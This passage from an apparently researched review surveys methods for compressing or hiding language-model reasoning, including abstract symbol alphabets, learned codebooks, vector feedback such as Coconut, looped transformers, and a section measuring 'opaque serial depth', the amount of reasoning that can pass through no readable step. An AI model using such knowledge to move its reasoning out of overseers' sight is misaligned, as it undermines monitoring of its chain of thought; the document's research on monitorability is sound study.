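Each symbol is one of 64 and carries at most 6 bits, so the 13-symbol string for the car problem carries at most 78 bits. That is about as much as a 23-digit number, and enough to record the few quantities that matter in such a problem. Written reasoning also carries less information than its length suggests. *Shorthand for Thought* (Zhao, Land and colleagues, 2026) estimated how unpredictable each token was in the reasoning of another model, QwQ-32B, and found an average of 1.27 bits outside stock phrases. At that rate, 1,500 tokens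 of reasoning carry about 1,900 bits.

The symbols carry less information than they could, because the model uses some far more than others. During reinforcement learning, their frequencies settled into roughly a power law, as in human languages, where a few words are very common and most are rare. The symbol F became by far the most common. If the frequencies followed the textbook version of this law, in which the second most common symbol appears half as often as the first and the third a third as often, each symbol would carry about 4.9 bits on average and the string of 13 about 63.

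Ramji and colleagues take the power law in symbol use as a sign that the model reuses symbols for recurring concepts. But uneven use is weak evidence of meaning, because reinforcement learning also strengthens symbols that appear in successful attempts without contributing to them. The version trained without a warm-up did no better than the untrained model, yet it also came to favour some symbols heavily, although its distribution was less like a power law.

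The symbols might also help by taking up space. Each extra position gives the model another column of vectors to compute with before it answers, whatever token occupies it. Researchers study this effect with filler or pause tokens, such as a row of dots, which carry no message because the model doesn't choose among them. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (London and Kanade, 2025) proved that pause tokens enlarge the set of functions that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute. In its experiments, two-layer models with pause tokens learned to tell whether a string contained an odd number of 1s, which they seemed unable to learn otherwise. Pause tokens let the model do more work in parallel at each layer, but they don't give it a longer sequence of steps.

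Early tests found no benefit from replacing a model's chain of thought with dots. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reported that small transformers could learn to use dots for computation, but they needed training examples that broke the task into parallel parts. Larger models have since acquired the ability without such training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) asked DeepSeek V3 to solve small systems of equations with no written reasoning. It got 31% right without filler text and 61% with it. Another model, Kimi K2.5, also did better when it wrote the filler itself.

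Brauer and colleagues converted the internal vectors at the filler positions into the nearest vocabulary tokens and found the intermediate results of the calculation. They also copied the stored vectors from one problem's filler positions into another problem. In simple addition questions, the first problem's answer rose from about 96th to 11th place among the model's candidates, and in 13% of cases the model gave that answer outright. The model was therefore using the dots to calculate, even though a reader would see nothing in them. The intermediate results appeared in an order resembling one ordinary forward pass spread over more positions, which fits the theory that filler adds parallel computation rather than extra steps. However, a large Qwen model gained a little from filler on one task and nothing on addition.

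Four of Ramji and colleagues' experiments bear on which explanation fits the abstract symbols:

- **Identical pause tokens.** Qwen3-8B scored 78.6% on MATH-500 when the researchers gave it 128 pause tokens in place of symbols. This suggests that room alone is not enough, but earlier work had found that pause tokens help little unless the model has met them in pretraining.
- **Alphabet size.** The researchers varied the number of symbols from 1 to 512. With one symbol, a model can vary only the length of the string, which conveys about 7 bits at most. Performance improved as the alphabet grew to 64 and then levelled off or declined slightly.
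- **Shuffling.** Putting the symbols in random order cut accuracy on MATH-500 from 90.6% to 82.8%, about the level of the untrained model. Shuffling leaves the number of positions unchanged.
- **Truncation.** Stopping the string after 32 symbols reduced accuracy from 90.8% to 84.6%. This removes both information and room, so it can't tell them apart.

The alphabet test is the best evidence that the choice of symbols matters, because a larger alphabet adds no positions. The shuffling result also supports this, although an unfamiliar order could confuse the model in ways unrelated to lost information. The extra positions may still contribute, and the experiments don't measure how much. A more direct test would give the model a string it wrote for a different problem and check whether its answer moved towards that problem's answer, much as Brauer and colleagues did with the vectors.

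### Notations that begin with text

Abstract symbols acquire their meaning during training, but in other designs the symbols stand for particular text or operations from the start. *ORION* (Tanmay, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) trains models to reason in a terse algebraic format. Zhao and colleagues turn stock phrases into single "supertokens". *Token Assorted* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) and *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replace passages of reasoning with numbered codes.

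All four groups used problems from MATH, the collection from which MATH-500 is drawn. They started from different models, so each row of the table compares a model reasoning in a new notation only with the same model reasoning in words.

| Design | Model | Tokens, words → new notation | Accuracy, words → new notation | Readable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORION | DeepSeek-R1, 1.5B version | 2,545 → 301 | 77% → 75% | Yes |
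| Supertokens | QwQ-32B | 4,441 → 4,183 | 80.6% → 80.5% | Yes |
| Token Assorted | Llama-3.1-8B | 624 → 572 | 32.9% → 37.2% | Text directly, codes through a decoder |
| Chang and colleagues' codes | Qwen3-VL-8B | 311 → 30 (reasoning only) | 69.4% → 54.0% | Through a decoder |

#### ORION's "Mentalese"

Tanmay and colleagues named their format after a philosophical hypothesis that people think in an internal symbolic language. Each step gives an operation and an expression, with no sentences. The car problem might look like this:

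SET: d; EQ: d/60 + 0.5 + d/80 = 4; SOLVE: d = 3.5 × 240/7; ANS: 120

Tanmay and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write about 40,000 solutions in this format and trained small models to imitate them. Average accuracy fell by 35.5 percentage points. They attribute the drop to the loss of words such as "wait" and "but", where the original models checked or revised their work. Reinforcement learning then restored most of the accuracy and added only a few hundred tokens per problem.

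The result in the table comes from a reward for correct answers alone. The researchers also devised a version that favours brevity, called Shorter Length Preference Optimization. When a group contains several correct attempts of different lengths, a correct attempt of L tokens receives

reward = 1 + 0.1 × (L_max − L) / (L_max − L_min)

where L_max and L_min are the lengths of the longest and shortest correct attempts. Correct attempts of 200, 500 and 800 tokens would receive 1.10, 1.05 and 1.00. If only one attempt is correct, it receives 1 however long it is.

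Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the small bonus on easy problems. If those three attempts are the whole group, their advantages are +1.22, 0 and −1.22, so the longest correct solution becomes much less likely. On hard problems, where most attempts fail, the score depends mostly on correctness. Training therefore pushes the model hardest to be brief on problems it already solves reliably.

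This reward did not always preserve accuracy. Agentica-24K, a stronger starting model, averaged about 49% across six mathematics tests. After Mentalese training followed by training with this reward, it averaged 43%, but wrote a quarter as many tokens or fewer on most of the tests.

In ORION, reinforcement learning on the original models took five to six days for 1,500 steps. Training the models on Mentalese first cut this time by a factor of seven to ten (seven to nine in the paper's summary), which would shorten the run to between half a day and a day. Both runs used the same problems and the same number of steps, so the saving came from faster attempts.

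Some of that saving comes from a difference in token limits. The researchers allowed the original models up to 8,000 tokens per attempt but limited the Mentalese models to 1,000 or 2,000. When they raised the limit to 4,000 or 8,000, the Mentalese models drifted back to long-winded reasoning, and training sometimes collapsed. An ordinary-language run with the shorter limit would show how much the notation contributed.

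Mentalese is designed so that anyone who knows algebra can read it when training begins. The reinforcement learning stage does nothing to keep it readable, because its rewards depend only on the final answer and sometimes on length.

#### Supertokens

Zhao and colleagues changed only the tokens a model uses to write its reasoning. They collected the model's own chains of thought and applied byte-pair encoding, the standard way to build a vocabulary, which repeatedly merges tokens that often occur side by side. They let merges cross word boundaries, so a phrase such as "Wait, hold on" could become one token. They then filtered the merges to keep mainly phrase openings and connecting phrases, and added the 250 most frequent to the vocabulary.

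Each new token's embedding started as the average of its parts' embeddings, which gave the token a rough initial meaning. With random embeddings instead, training was unstable and the model didn't learn to use the new tokens. Ramji and colleagues' symbols also start from random embeddings, but a much longer warm-up is meant to give them a use.

Across three models and five mathematics tests, supertokens shortened the reasoning by an average of 8.1%. The same fine-tuning without supertokens shortened it by about 0.5%, so the new vocabulary accounts for nearly all of the reduction. The evidence that accuracy stayed the same is weaker. Of 15 comparisons, three showed that any change was smaller than two percentage points, 11 were inconclusive, and one showed a drop of 3.3 points.

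The saving is small partly because the merged phrases cover only about 15% of the tokens. Once a model has started a long stock phrase, the remaining words are also almost certain, so merging them saves forward passes but removes few choices. It should therefore do little to make correct solutions easier to find. The advantage is that a supertoken always expands to the same words, so the software can print the complete reasoning without translating it.

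#### Learned codebooks

Su and colleagues built their codes by vector quantisation. One network, the encoder, turns 16 tokens of text into a vector. The system replaces this vector with the nearest of 1,024 stored vectors, and a second network, the decoder, rebuilds the original text from the stored vector and the prompt. Training adjusts the encoder, the stored vectors and the decoder to make the rebuilt text more accurate. Each stored vector's number then becomes a new token in the language model's vocabulary.

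A code chosen from a set of 1,024 carries 10 bits. Zhao and colleagues measured 1.27 bits per token, and at that rate 16 tokens of reasoning would carry about 20 bits, so a code that replaces them will usually lose some detail. The prompt can supply some of the lost detail, such as the numbers in the question.

To train the language model, Su and colleagues replaced the beginning of each solution, a random length of up to 256 tokens, with codes and left the rest in words. This made responses 17% shorter on average. For the 8B Llama model, it also raised average accuracy on seven mathematics tests from 33.4% to 37.9%. The researchers suggest that the remaining text helps the model connect the codes with language it already knows. When they replaced all the reasoning with codes, the average fell to 15.0%. It isn't clear why partial replacement improved accuracy. The researchers observed that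 the model attended more to numbers and operations, but they examined only two problems.

Chang and colleagues replaced all the written reasoning and achieved much greater compression, but with the 15-point loss shown in the table. Their method turns each written solution into an image, compresses the image into vectors, and matches these to a codebook of 10,000 entries. Accuracy improved as the codebook grew to that size, but not beyond it. As with the abstract symbols, reinforcement learning needed a supervised start. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, a 4B model scored 63.3% after the full training and 21.4% without the supervised stage.

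The reinforcement learning also rewards codes that decode into useful text. A decoder translates the codes into words, and a frozen language model tries to answer the question using the translation. If it succeeds, the codes receive extra reward. This reward raised accuracy on GSM8K from 59.6% to 63.3%.

A decoder makes codes easier to inspect, but its output is a reconstruction and can get details wrong. In one of Chang and colleagues' examples, the decoder turns Eliza into Ethan and adds "extra comic pays". In another, it turns metres into miles. The final answers are still correct, and the researchers consider these errors trivial, but a reader can't tell from the translation alone which details were in the codes and which the decoder added. Abstract Chain-of-Thought has no decoder. Ramji and colleagues avoided tying the symbols to written solutions so that the model could find ways of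 reasoning that those solutions don't contain. A translation of its symbols therefore can't be checked against an original text.

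## How do models reason in vectors instead of symbols?

A model that reasons in abstract tokens must still choose one symbol at each step. Latent reasoning removes this requirement, and researchers have built it in two main ways. In recurrent depth, the model loops through layers before producing each token. In vector feedback, the model uses the vector from its top layer as its next input, instead of the embedding of a written token. Vector feedback is harder to train, and it allows far longer stretches of reasoning that nobody can read.

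### How much can a vector hold?

The usual argument for vectors is that they have more bandwidth than tokens. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂(100,000), or about 16.6 bits. A vector of 4,096 numbers, each stored in 16 bits, takes up 65,536 bits, nearly 4,000 times as many. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) calculates a ratio of about 2,700 for a smaller vector.

The usable amount is far lower, partly because a network can't distinguish two vectors that differ only in their last digits. *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) therefore multiplies the number of dimensions by the "effective" bits in each. A textbook formula for noisy channels gives a feel for the size of this correction:

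effective bits per number = ½ log₂(1 + signal power / noise power)

If the noise is as strong as the signal, each number carries half a bit and the whole vector carries 2,048 bits. That is over 100 times as much as a token carries, but only 3% of the bits used to store the vector.

The vector fed back to the model contains no new facts, because the model computes it from the text so far and could in principle compute it again. An ordinary transformer already keeps most of its earlier vectors in a cache that higher layers can read at later positions. But *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) points out that the top layer's output never enters this cache. Vector feedback lets the model reuse that output without putting it into words or recomputing it.

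### Coconut

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, introduced the best-known version of vector feedback, called Coconut (short for "chain of continuous thought"). The Meta team started with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and taught it to reason in words. They then replaced the written steps with vectors, one step at a time from the beginning. With two vectors per step, the car problem would go through these stages:

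| Stage | What comes between the question and the answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4 − 0.5 = 3.5; d/60 + d/80 = 7d/240; d = 120 |
| 1 | 2 vectors; d/60 + d/80 = 7d/240; d = 120 |
| 2 | 4 vectors; d = 120 |
| 3 | 6 vectors |

Training scores only the remaining words, so the first two vectors don't have to encode "3.5" as long as they help the model predict what follows. Unlike a choice of token, a vector can change by tiny amounts, so training can trace an error in the answer back through the vectors and adjust how the model produces them.

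The researchers tested the method on GSM8K's school-level word problems and on two sets of logic puzzles about invented categories, ProntoQA and ProsQA. The chain of deductions in ProntoQA is fairly direct, while ProsQA, which they created, has many more dead ends. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Training | GSM8K | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.9 | 98.8 | 77.5 |
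| Answers only | 16.5 | 93.8 | 76.7 |
| Coconut | 34.1 | 99.8 | 97.0 |
| Coconut without the stages | 14.4 | 52.4 | 76.1 |
| Same stages, but nothing replaces the removed steps | 21.6 | 99.9 | 95.5 |
| Same stages, with pause tokens instead of vectors | 24.1 | 100.0 | 96.6 |

The ProsQA result attracted the most interest. Hao and colleagues made the model switch to words after its first vector and found that it spread its probability over several possible next deductions. They concluded that a vector can hold several paths at once, so the model can search them in parallel. But a model with no vectors scored 95.5% after the same staged training. Most of the gain over written reasoning therefore came from the training schedule, and the parallel search, if it happens, was hardly needed.

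On GSM8K, the vectors added 10 points over pause tokens, but Coconut remained almost 9 points below written reasoning. The vectors had far more nominal capacity than the written solutions, but the model hadn't learned to use it well. GPT-2's vectors have 768 numbers each, so six of them take up about 74,000 bits at 16 bits per number. The written solutions averaged 25 tokens, which carry at most 390 bits.

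### Why vector feedback slows training

A developer trains an ordinary model on text that is already complete, so the software can feed in the correct token at every position and process all the positions together, one layer at a time. A 24-layer model processes 8,192 tokens in 24 rounds of work, each spread across thousands of processor cores.

With vector feedback, the input at each position includes the top-layer vector from the position before. The software can't begin a position until the previous one has passed through all 24 layers, so the same text takes 8,192 × 24, or 196,608, rounds. The amount of arithmetic hardly changes, but most of the hardware sits idle. The backward half of training, which calculates how to adjust the weights, has to go through the same steps in reverse, one at a time.

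Coconut is practical because it uses few vectors. Training on a problem with *n* vectors takes *n* + 1 passes, so a thousand vectors would take 1,001. GSM8K takes only seven, and Hao and colleagues already describe the repeated passes as an obstacle to parallel training.

The same difficulty arises in reinforcement learning. Every model produces its rollouts one token at a time, but an ordinary model can score all the tokens of a finished rollout in one parallel pass. Wang and colleagues explain that if a model with vector feedback has changed since it produced the rollout, the software must rebuild the vectors position by position to score the tokens exactly. They suggest reusing the old vectors or estimating the new ones, but have not tested either in reinforcement learning.

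### Closing the gap with written reasoning

Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, blamed Coconut's shortfall on forgetting between stages and replaced the stages with a single round of training. The same model alternates between two roles. As "teacher" it learns to write out the solution, and as "student" it produces six vectors and then the answer. The training minimises

L = α L_teacher + β L_student + γ L_match

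The first two terms measure errors in the teacher's text and the student's answer, and α, β and γ are the weights of the three terms. The third term compares the teacher's and student's internal vectors at one position, the colon in "The answer is:", and averages the differences over all layers. By that point the teacher has read the written solution, so matching its vectors trains the student to reach a similar internal state without reading the solution. The researchers left out the last step of each solution because the teacher could otherwise copy the answer from it and teach the student nothing about the reasoning.

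With GPT-2, CODI scored 43.7% on GSM8K, against 44.1% for written reasoning, and ran about 2.7 times as fast as written reasoning. With a Llama model of 1 billion parameters, CODI scored 55.6%, against 61.6% for written reasoning.

A later method, SIM-CoT, gives each vector its own target. It adds a decoder that learns to reconstruct the first written step from the first vector, the second from the second, and so on (*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, 2026). Developers can also use the decoder afterwards to inspect the vectors.

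In *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers*, Fan, Svete and Lee (2026) compared these methods with their own, LOTUS, at three model sizes. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K.

| Method | GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | Llama 3.2 (1 billion) | Llama 3.2 (3 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.7 | 58.4 | 71.5 |
| Answers only | 19.1 | 28.8 | 38.3 |
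| CODI | 42.0 | 52.7 | 60.8 |
| CODI with SIM-CoT | 42.6 | 56.1 | 62.3 |
| LOTUS | 44.1 | 57.3 | 70.0 |

CODI's disadvantage grows from less than 1 point to almost 11 as the models get larger. LOTUS stays within 1.5 points of written reasoning at every size.

LOTUS reserves 150 positions between the question and the answer, 25 for each of six steps. It runs the whole model over all of these positions at once, adds the resulting vectors to the inputs, and repeats, for six passes in total. The number of sequential passes is therefore fixed, however many words the solution would take. During training, each final vector has to predict the token at the corresponding place in the written solution. With the 3-billion-parameter model, the reasoning took 133 milliseconds per problem, compared with 339 for written algebra. When the researchers trained on solutions in full sentences instead, LOTUS took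 141 milliseconds and written reasoning took 964, with nearly equal accuracy.

Both the loops and the written targets contribute to accuracy. Versions trained with two, four and six loops scored 14.6%, 52.6% and 70.0%. Without the written targets, the six-loop version scored 63.3%. So the latent method that comes closest to written reasoning also ties its vectors very closely to text. It needs a written solution for each training problem, which limits how far it can develop ways of reasoning that people haven't written down.

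The test, GSM8K, was also easy by current standards, with 99% of its solutions having six steps or fewer. It's unclear how a fixed grid of 150 positions could replace the tens of thousands of tokens that a model like DeepSeek-R1 may write on a competition problem.

### Feeding back a vector along with each token

Other groups have kept the written token and sent a vector along with it. In the "full-bandwidth transformer" of Wang and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, the next input is

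(W_H h) ⊙ σ(W_G e)

Here h is the previous top-layer vector and e is the embedding of the token just written. W_H and W_G are learned matrices, σ squeezes each number into the range from 0 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two results number by number. The token thus controls how much of each part of the vector gets through.

To keep training parallel, the researchers approximate the feedback with repeated passes over the whole text. The first pass is ordinary. Before each later pass, the software shifts every top-layer vector one position to the right and combines it with the token there. After three passes, a vector can influence inputs only up to two positions ahead, yet the vectors had almost stopped changing by then. Wang and colleagues say the exact reason is unclear. *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) describes a related design in which two passes were enough and a third brought negligible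 improvement. Huang, He and colleagues (2026) built another, the Latent Recurrent Transformer, which also needs only one forward pass for each token it writes.

Wang and colleagues trained models with 1 billion parameters on up to 400 billion tokens. The table compares an ordinary transformer with a feedback model after both had learned to follow instructions. The last three columns show results for the same feedback model used in different ways.

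| Test | Ordinary transformer | Feedback switched off | Feedback on | Feedback on, with a second pass over the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 68.4 | 68.1 | 70.7 | 73.1 |
| MATH-500 | 46.4 | 45.4 | 49.0 | 48.8 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 44.9 | 45.7 | 46.4 | 48.8 |
| MBPP (programming) | 40.3 | 40.2 | 41.4 | 42.3 |

Switching on the feedback raised every score, by 0.7 to 3.6 points, and added less than 1% to the computation per token. Because of its extra passes, the feedback model took 1.5 times as much computation to train as the ordinary model. An ordinary model trained with the same amount of computation might have made up part of the difference.

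Before instruction training, the models also tended to write shorter reasoning with feedback on, as expected if some of the working had moved into the vectors. The effect was weaker afterward. The researchers suspect that the example solutions, which came from ordinary written reasoning, taught the models to write out every step again.

### Do tokens correct errors?

Any system that feeds continuous numbers back into itself can accumulate errors. If a vector is off by 1% and each step makes the error 10% larger, the error is larger than the vector after 49 steps.

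Writing a token interrupts this process. The model chooses one entry from its vocabulary and begins the next step with that entry's exact embedding, so an error too small to change the choice disappears from the input. Digital electronics resists noise in the same way, by rounding each voltage to a 0 or a 1. But an error large enough to change the token survives, and may do more damage than before. Small errors also remain in the cached vectors, although in an ordinary transformer they can only move from lower layers to higher ones, so they pass through a limited number of layers.

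The experimental evidence that errors accumulate is stronger than the evidence that tokens help. When Wang and colleagues trained a model with at most two passes, its predictions became unstable once the feedback ran for longer than in training. Using three passes in 3% of the training batches kept the predictions stable for at least 30 rounds. The team also added a little random noise to the vectors during training to teach the model to tolerate small deviations. They suggest that the vectors settle quickly partly because the token in each input stays fixed, which would fit the idea that tokens have a steadying effect.

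### Running the same layers again

Recurrent depth avoids the long chain across positions because each position loops through the layers before the model writes anything. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) describes an eight-layer model. Two layers turn the tokens into vectors, four form a block that the model can repeat, and two turn the result into probabilities for the next token. With 32 repetitions, each token passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. The block starts from a random vector and receives the input again on every loop, which keeps the calculation stable and tied to the text.

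The model has 3.5 billion parameters and was trained on 800 billion tokens. The number of loops varied at random around an average of 32 during training, so that users could later choose how much computation to use. Extra loops kept helping for longer on GSM8K than on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions that require less reasoning. Geiping and colleagues report improvements up to a computing load "equivalent to 50 billion parameters". This figure describes the amount of computation rather than the quality of the answers. The repeated block contains 1.5 billion parameters, so using it 32 times takes as much computation as using 48 billion parameters once.

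All the positions can go through each loop together, so a text of any length takes 132 rounds. Training still needs a lot of memory, because the software has to store the intermediate results of every loop it uses to calculate weight changes. Geiping and colleagues used only the last eight loops. *Truncate or Not?* (2026) describes such shortcuts as the common method for looped language models, and says they save memory and computation but bias the weight changes.

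*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes Ouro, a larger project that trained two models on 7.7 trillion tokens. The models have 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters and run their entire stack of layers four times. On most benchmarks they matched standard models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. This saves memory but not computation, since running 1.4 billion parameters four times takes about as much computation as running 5.6 billion once.

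Ouro can also stop early. After each loop, a small component called a gate estimates the probability that the model should stop there. If the estimates for the first three loops are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6, the chance of having stopped rises from 0.2 to 0.6 and then 0.84. The model stops once this chance reaches a set threshold, so it stops after the second loop if the threshold is 0.5 and after the third if it is 0.8. When Zhu and colleagues trained the gate only to improve predictions, it tended to favour the last loop, so they added a reward for spreading the probability over different loops.

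In controlled tests, looped and ordinary models both stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, but the looped models were much better at combining facts, for instance when a question required using two in succession. This makes sense if storing facts takes parameters while combining them takes a sequence of steps.

More loops bring diminishing returns. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) fitted the results of a 4-layer block, run up to 12 times, with

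accuracy = α log(D) + β

where D is the total number of layers that a token passes through. Each doubling of depth adds the same amount, so going from 6 loops to 12 helps only as much as going from 1 to 2.

Researchers disagree about whether looping is worth the extra computation. Running a model N times multiplies the training computation by about N, so *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) argues that a looped model has to beat an ordinary one given the same amount of computation, which is a harder test than beating one with the same number of parameters. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) cites earlier work in which looped models did about as well as ordinary ones on reasoning but much worse on memorisation. In another comparison it cites, more looping always gave worse results when total depth was equal and the model size and amount of data were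 optimal. That may be why developers loop sparingly in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. According to *Truncate or Not?*, such models commonly use two loops.

### Measuring how much reasoning can stay hidden

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) of Google DeepMind, in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, proposed comparing these designs by their opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest chain of computation that passes through no readable step. They calculate it by breaking the model down into simple operations with at most two inputs and counting how many have to happen one after another. Adding eight numbers, for example, takes three rounds, because each round adds the numbers in pairs and halves how many are left. Adding n numbers takes about log₂ n rounds. The count is an upper limit,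 because there might be a way to do the same calculation in fewer steps.

By this method, the Gemma 3 models, which have 1 to 27 billion parameters, have depths of 4,490 to 11,662. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, use slightly different rules and give a simple approximation for a standard transformer:

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

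L is the number of layers, d the number of entries in each vector, and S the length of the text in tokens. ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For a model with 60 layers, 4,096 entries per vector and a text of 131,072 tokens, the depth is 60 × (48 + 17 + 17), or 4,920. The table applies these rules to variations on this model.

| Design | Calculation | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model that writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning | 4,920 | 4,920 |
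| Looped model that runs all its layers 4 times per token | 4 × 4,920 | 19,680 |
| Model that writes 128 abstract tokens | 128 × 4,920 | 629,760 |
| Model that feeds back 1,000 vectors | 1,000 × 4,920 | 4,920,000 |

The ordinary model also performs nearly 5 million operations in sequence over its 1,000 tokens, but a readable token interrupts the chain every 4,920 operations. Vector feedback removes those interruptions. The full-bandwidth transformer writes tokens alongside its vectors, but its opaque depth is just as high because information can still pass from step to step through the vectors alone.

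Existing prototypes are much shallower than the bottom row suggests. By the same formula, Coconut's six passes through the 12 layers of GPT-2 have a depth of about 4,800, and Geiping and colleagues' model reaches about 10,700 at 32 loops. Both are within the range of ordinary models, since Sheffield and colleagues found no open model with written reasoning above 17,000. With vector feedback, however, depth rises with every step of reasoning, and current models often take thousands of steps. A looped model's depth rises with the number of loops, which developers have reason to limit. Geiping and colleagues also proposed letting different loops share the same cache, which Sheffield and colleagues warn would make a looped model's depth grow with the length of the text too.

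The measure depends on what counts as readable. Sheffield and colleagues count any token whose meaning comes from pretraining, even if reinforcement learning has since made the reasoning hard to follow. Shorthand that has drifted during training therefore doesn't add to the depth, but abstract tokens multiply it. They chose this rule so that developers could calculate the depth from a model's design before training it. The figure is an upper limit on how much sequential reasoning a model could do without producing readable tokens, and a model may use only a fraction of it. They still consider a doubling significant, because it would match years of growth in ordinary models. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Astra reportedly loops some of its layers.

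## Do these methods save training data, or only words?

Most of the measured savings are in the tokens a model writes after training. A method can also save three kinds of training data: the text a model reads in pretraining, the worked examples it imitates, and the rollouts it makes during reinforcement learning. There is good evidence of savings in pretraining text, but the largest savings come from adding plain-English explanations. When models learn from equal sets of worked examples, those that reason in words have so far done better. The evidence on rollouts is mixed and comes from uneven comparisons.

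### Pretraining text

Tack, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Pretraining with Continuous Concepts*, tested whether internal vectors can help a model learn more from the same text. Their method, CoCoMix, uses an already trained model, the 124-million-parameter GPT-2. A network called a sparse autoencoder breaks GPT-2's vectors into many separate features, some of which correspond to recognisable concepts. For each token of training text, CoCoMix selects the concepts that most affect GPT-2's next prediction. The new model learns to predict these concepts as well as the next token. It then compresses its predicted concepts into a single vector and inserts this into its own sequence for the remaining layers to use.

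In training runs of up to 200 billion tokens, a CoCoMix model with 1.38 billion parameters performed about as well as an ordinary model while training on 21.5% fewer tokens. The method probably didn't save computation, because the vectors it inserts double the number of positions in every layer above the insertion point. If every position requires the same amount of computation, CoCoMix uses as much as ordinary training when about 27% of the layers are above that point, and more when a larger share are. It also requires running GPT-2 over the training text, which adds computation.

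Part of CoCoMix's benefit comes from GPT-2 rather than from the inserted vectors. In tests with a 69-million-parameter model, inserting vectors had little effect unless the model also learned to predict GPT-2's concepts. Learning with these concepts did help more than imitating GPT-2's outputs alone. After 20 billion tokens, the largest ordinary model averaged 48.7% on five tests, a version that also imitated GPT-2's predictions averaged 49.1%, and the CoCoMix version averaged 49.7%. The inserted vectors are also easier to inspect than Coconut's. When the researchers amplified a concept linked to website addresses in a smaller CoCoMix model, it began writing them.

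Adding written explanations to the training text has saved far more. In *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025) observe that published text leaves out most of the thinking behind it. "Latent" here means unwritten. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini read mathematical web pages and fill in the missing background and steps in English. They then trained TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, further on these pages, using up to 8 billion tokens for each version.

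| Training text | Original text used | MATH (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same pages, repeated | 480 million tokens | 5.7 | 5.8 |
| New pages throughout | 8 billion tokens | 11.2 | 13.3 |
| Pages rewritten to include reasoning | 480 million tokens | 19.4 | 21.1 |
| Pages with thoughts added | 480 million tokens | 25.4 | 33.6 |

The model trained with the added thoughts scored more than twice as high as the one trained on 17 times as much original text. Some of this gain surely came from what GPT-4o-mini had already learned. To reduce this effect, Ruan and colleagues used its thoughts only for a small starter set and had the trained model write the rest. The model drafted four thoughts for each passage, and the software was more likely to select drafts that were plausible in themselves and made the passage easier to predict. A new model trained on the selected thoughts then wrote the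 next set. Scores improved for at least three rounds, so extra computation can compensate for a smaller supply of text.

Wang, Yang and colleagues at Microsoft tried a similar method on a larger scale in *Thinking Augmented Pre-training* (2025). They trained two 8-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens. The first was trained on ordinary documents, and the second on documents followed by an expert-style explanation written by an existing reasoning model. The second model averaged 43.9% on five tests, compared with 26.2% for the first. It reached the first model's level with about a third of the training tokens. Since roughly two-thirds of its tokens were explanations, it needed only about a ninth as much original text.

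Four of the five tests asked for step-by-step answers, which the model had a chance to practise when it trained on the explanations. But its score also rose from 66.5% to 75.0% on the fifth, a set of yes-or-no reading questions. The comparison leaves out the compute used to train the model that wrote the explanations and to run it over the documents.

Both projects needed less training data because they made the text longer. This fits the theory that detailed steps help a learner rule out wrong methods, and it means developers can need less pretraining text without making anything harder to read.

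### Worked examples

*Latent-GRPO* (2026), a paper from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, compares models trained on the same data to reason either in words or in "soft tokens". Each soft token is a vector, a weighted average of the embeddings of the ten most likely next words. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 52.7% on four school-level mathematics tests when it reasoned in words and 50.5% when it used soft tokens. On four harder tests, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 29.9% with words and 27.0% with soft tokens. The soft-token models also made 70 passes through their data in the final stage of training, compared with 10 for the models that used words.

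The gap is similar for abstract symbols. Before reinforcement learning, Ramji and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model scored 89.8% on MATH-500 after training on solutions in words, and 88.0% after the warm-up for symbols.

Off-Policy's blog post *Reimagining Chain-of-Thought* describes a smaller test of two designed notations. Cipher uses Greek letters and other symbols, while State Machine writes "half of 48, plus 48" roughly as S0[48] → S1[÷2=24] → S2[48⊕24=72]. A larger model translated existing solutions into each notation, and Qwen3-8B was trained on the translations. Reinforcement learning then rewarded answers that were correct and short. The table gives results on GSM8K.

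| Reasoning | Accuracy after worked examples | Accuracy after reinforcement learning | Reasoning tokens, before → after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary words | 90.9% | 90.2% | 124 → 57 |
| Cipher | 83.2% | 84.1% | 58 → 44 |
| State Machine | 86.7% | 87.1% | 62 → 57 |

Ordinary words gave the best accuracy at both stages. On a reading-comprehension test, the three versions finished within two points of each other.

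All these comparisons use a single quantity of worked examples. A notation could give better results with 1,000 examples and worse results with 100,000, and researchers would have to test several quantities to find out. The results so far show no sign that these methods save training data.

### Practice attempts

The theoretical case for a compact notation is strongest in reinforcement learning, but vectors are hard to train this way. The usual update adjusts the probability of each step, and a vector that the model computes without sampling has no probability to adjust.

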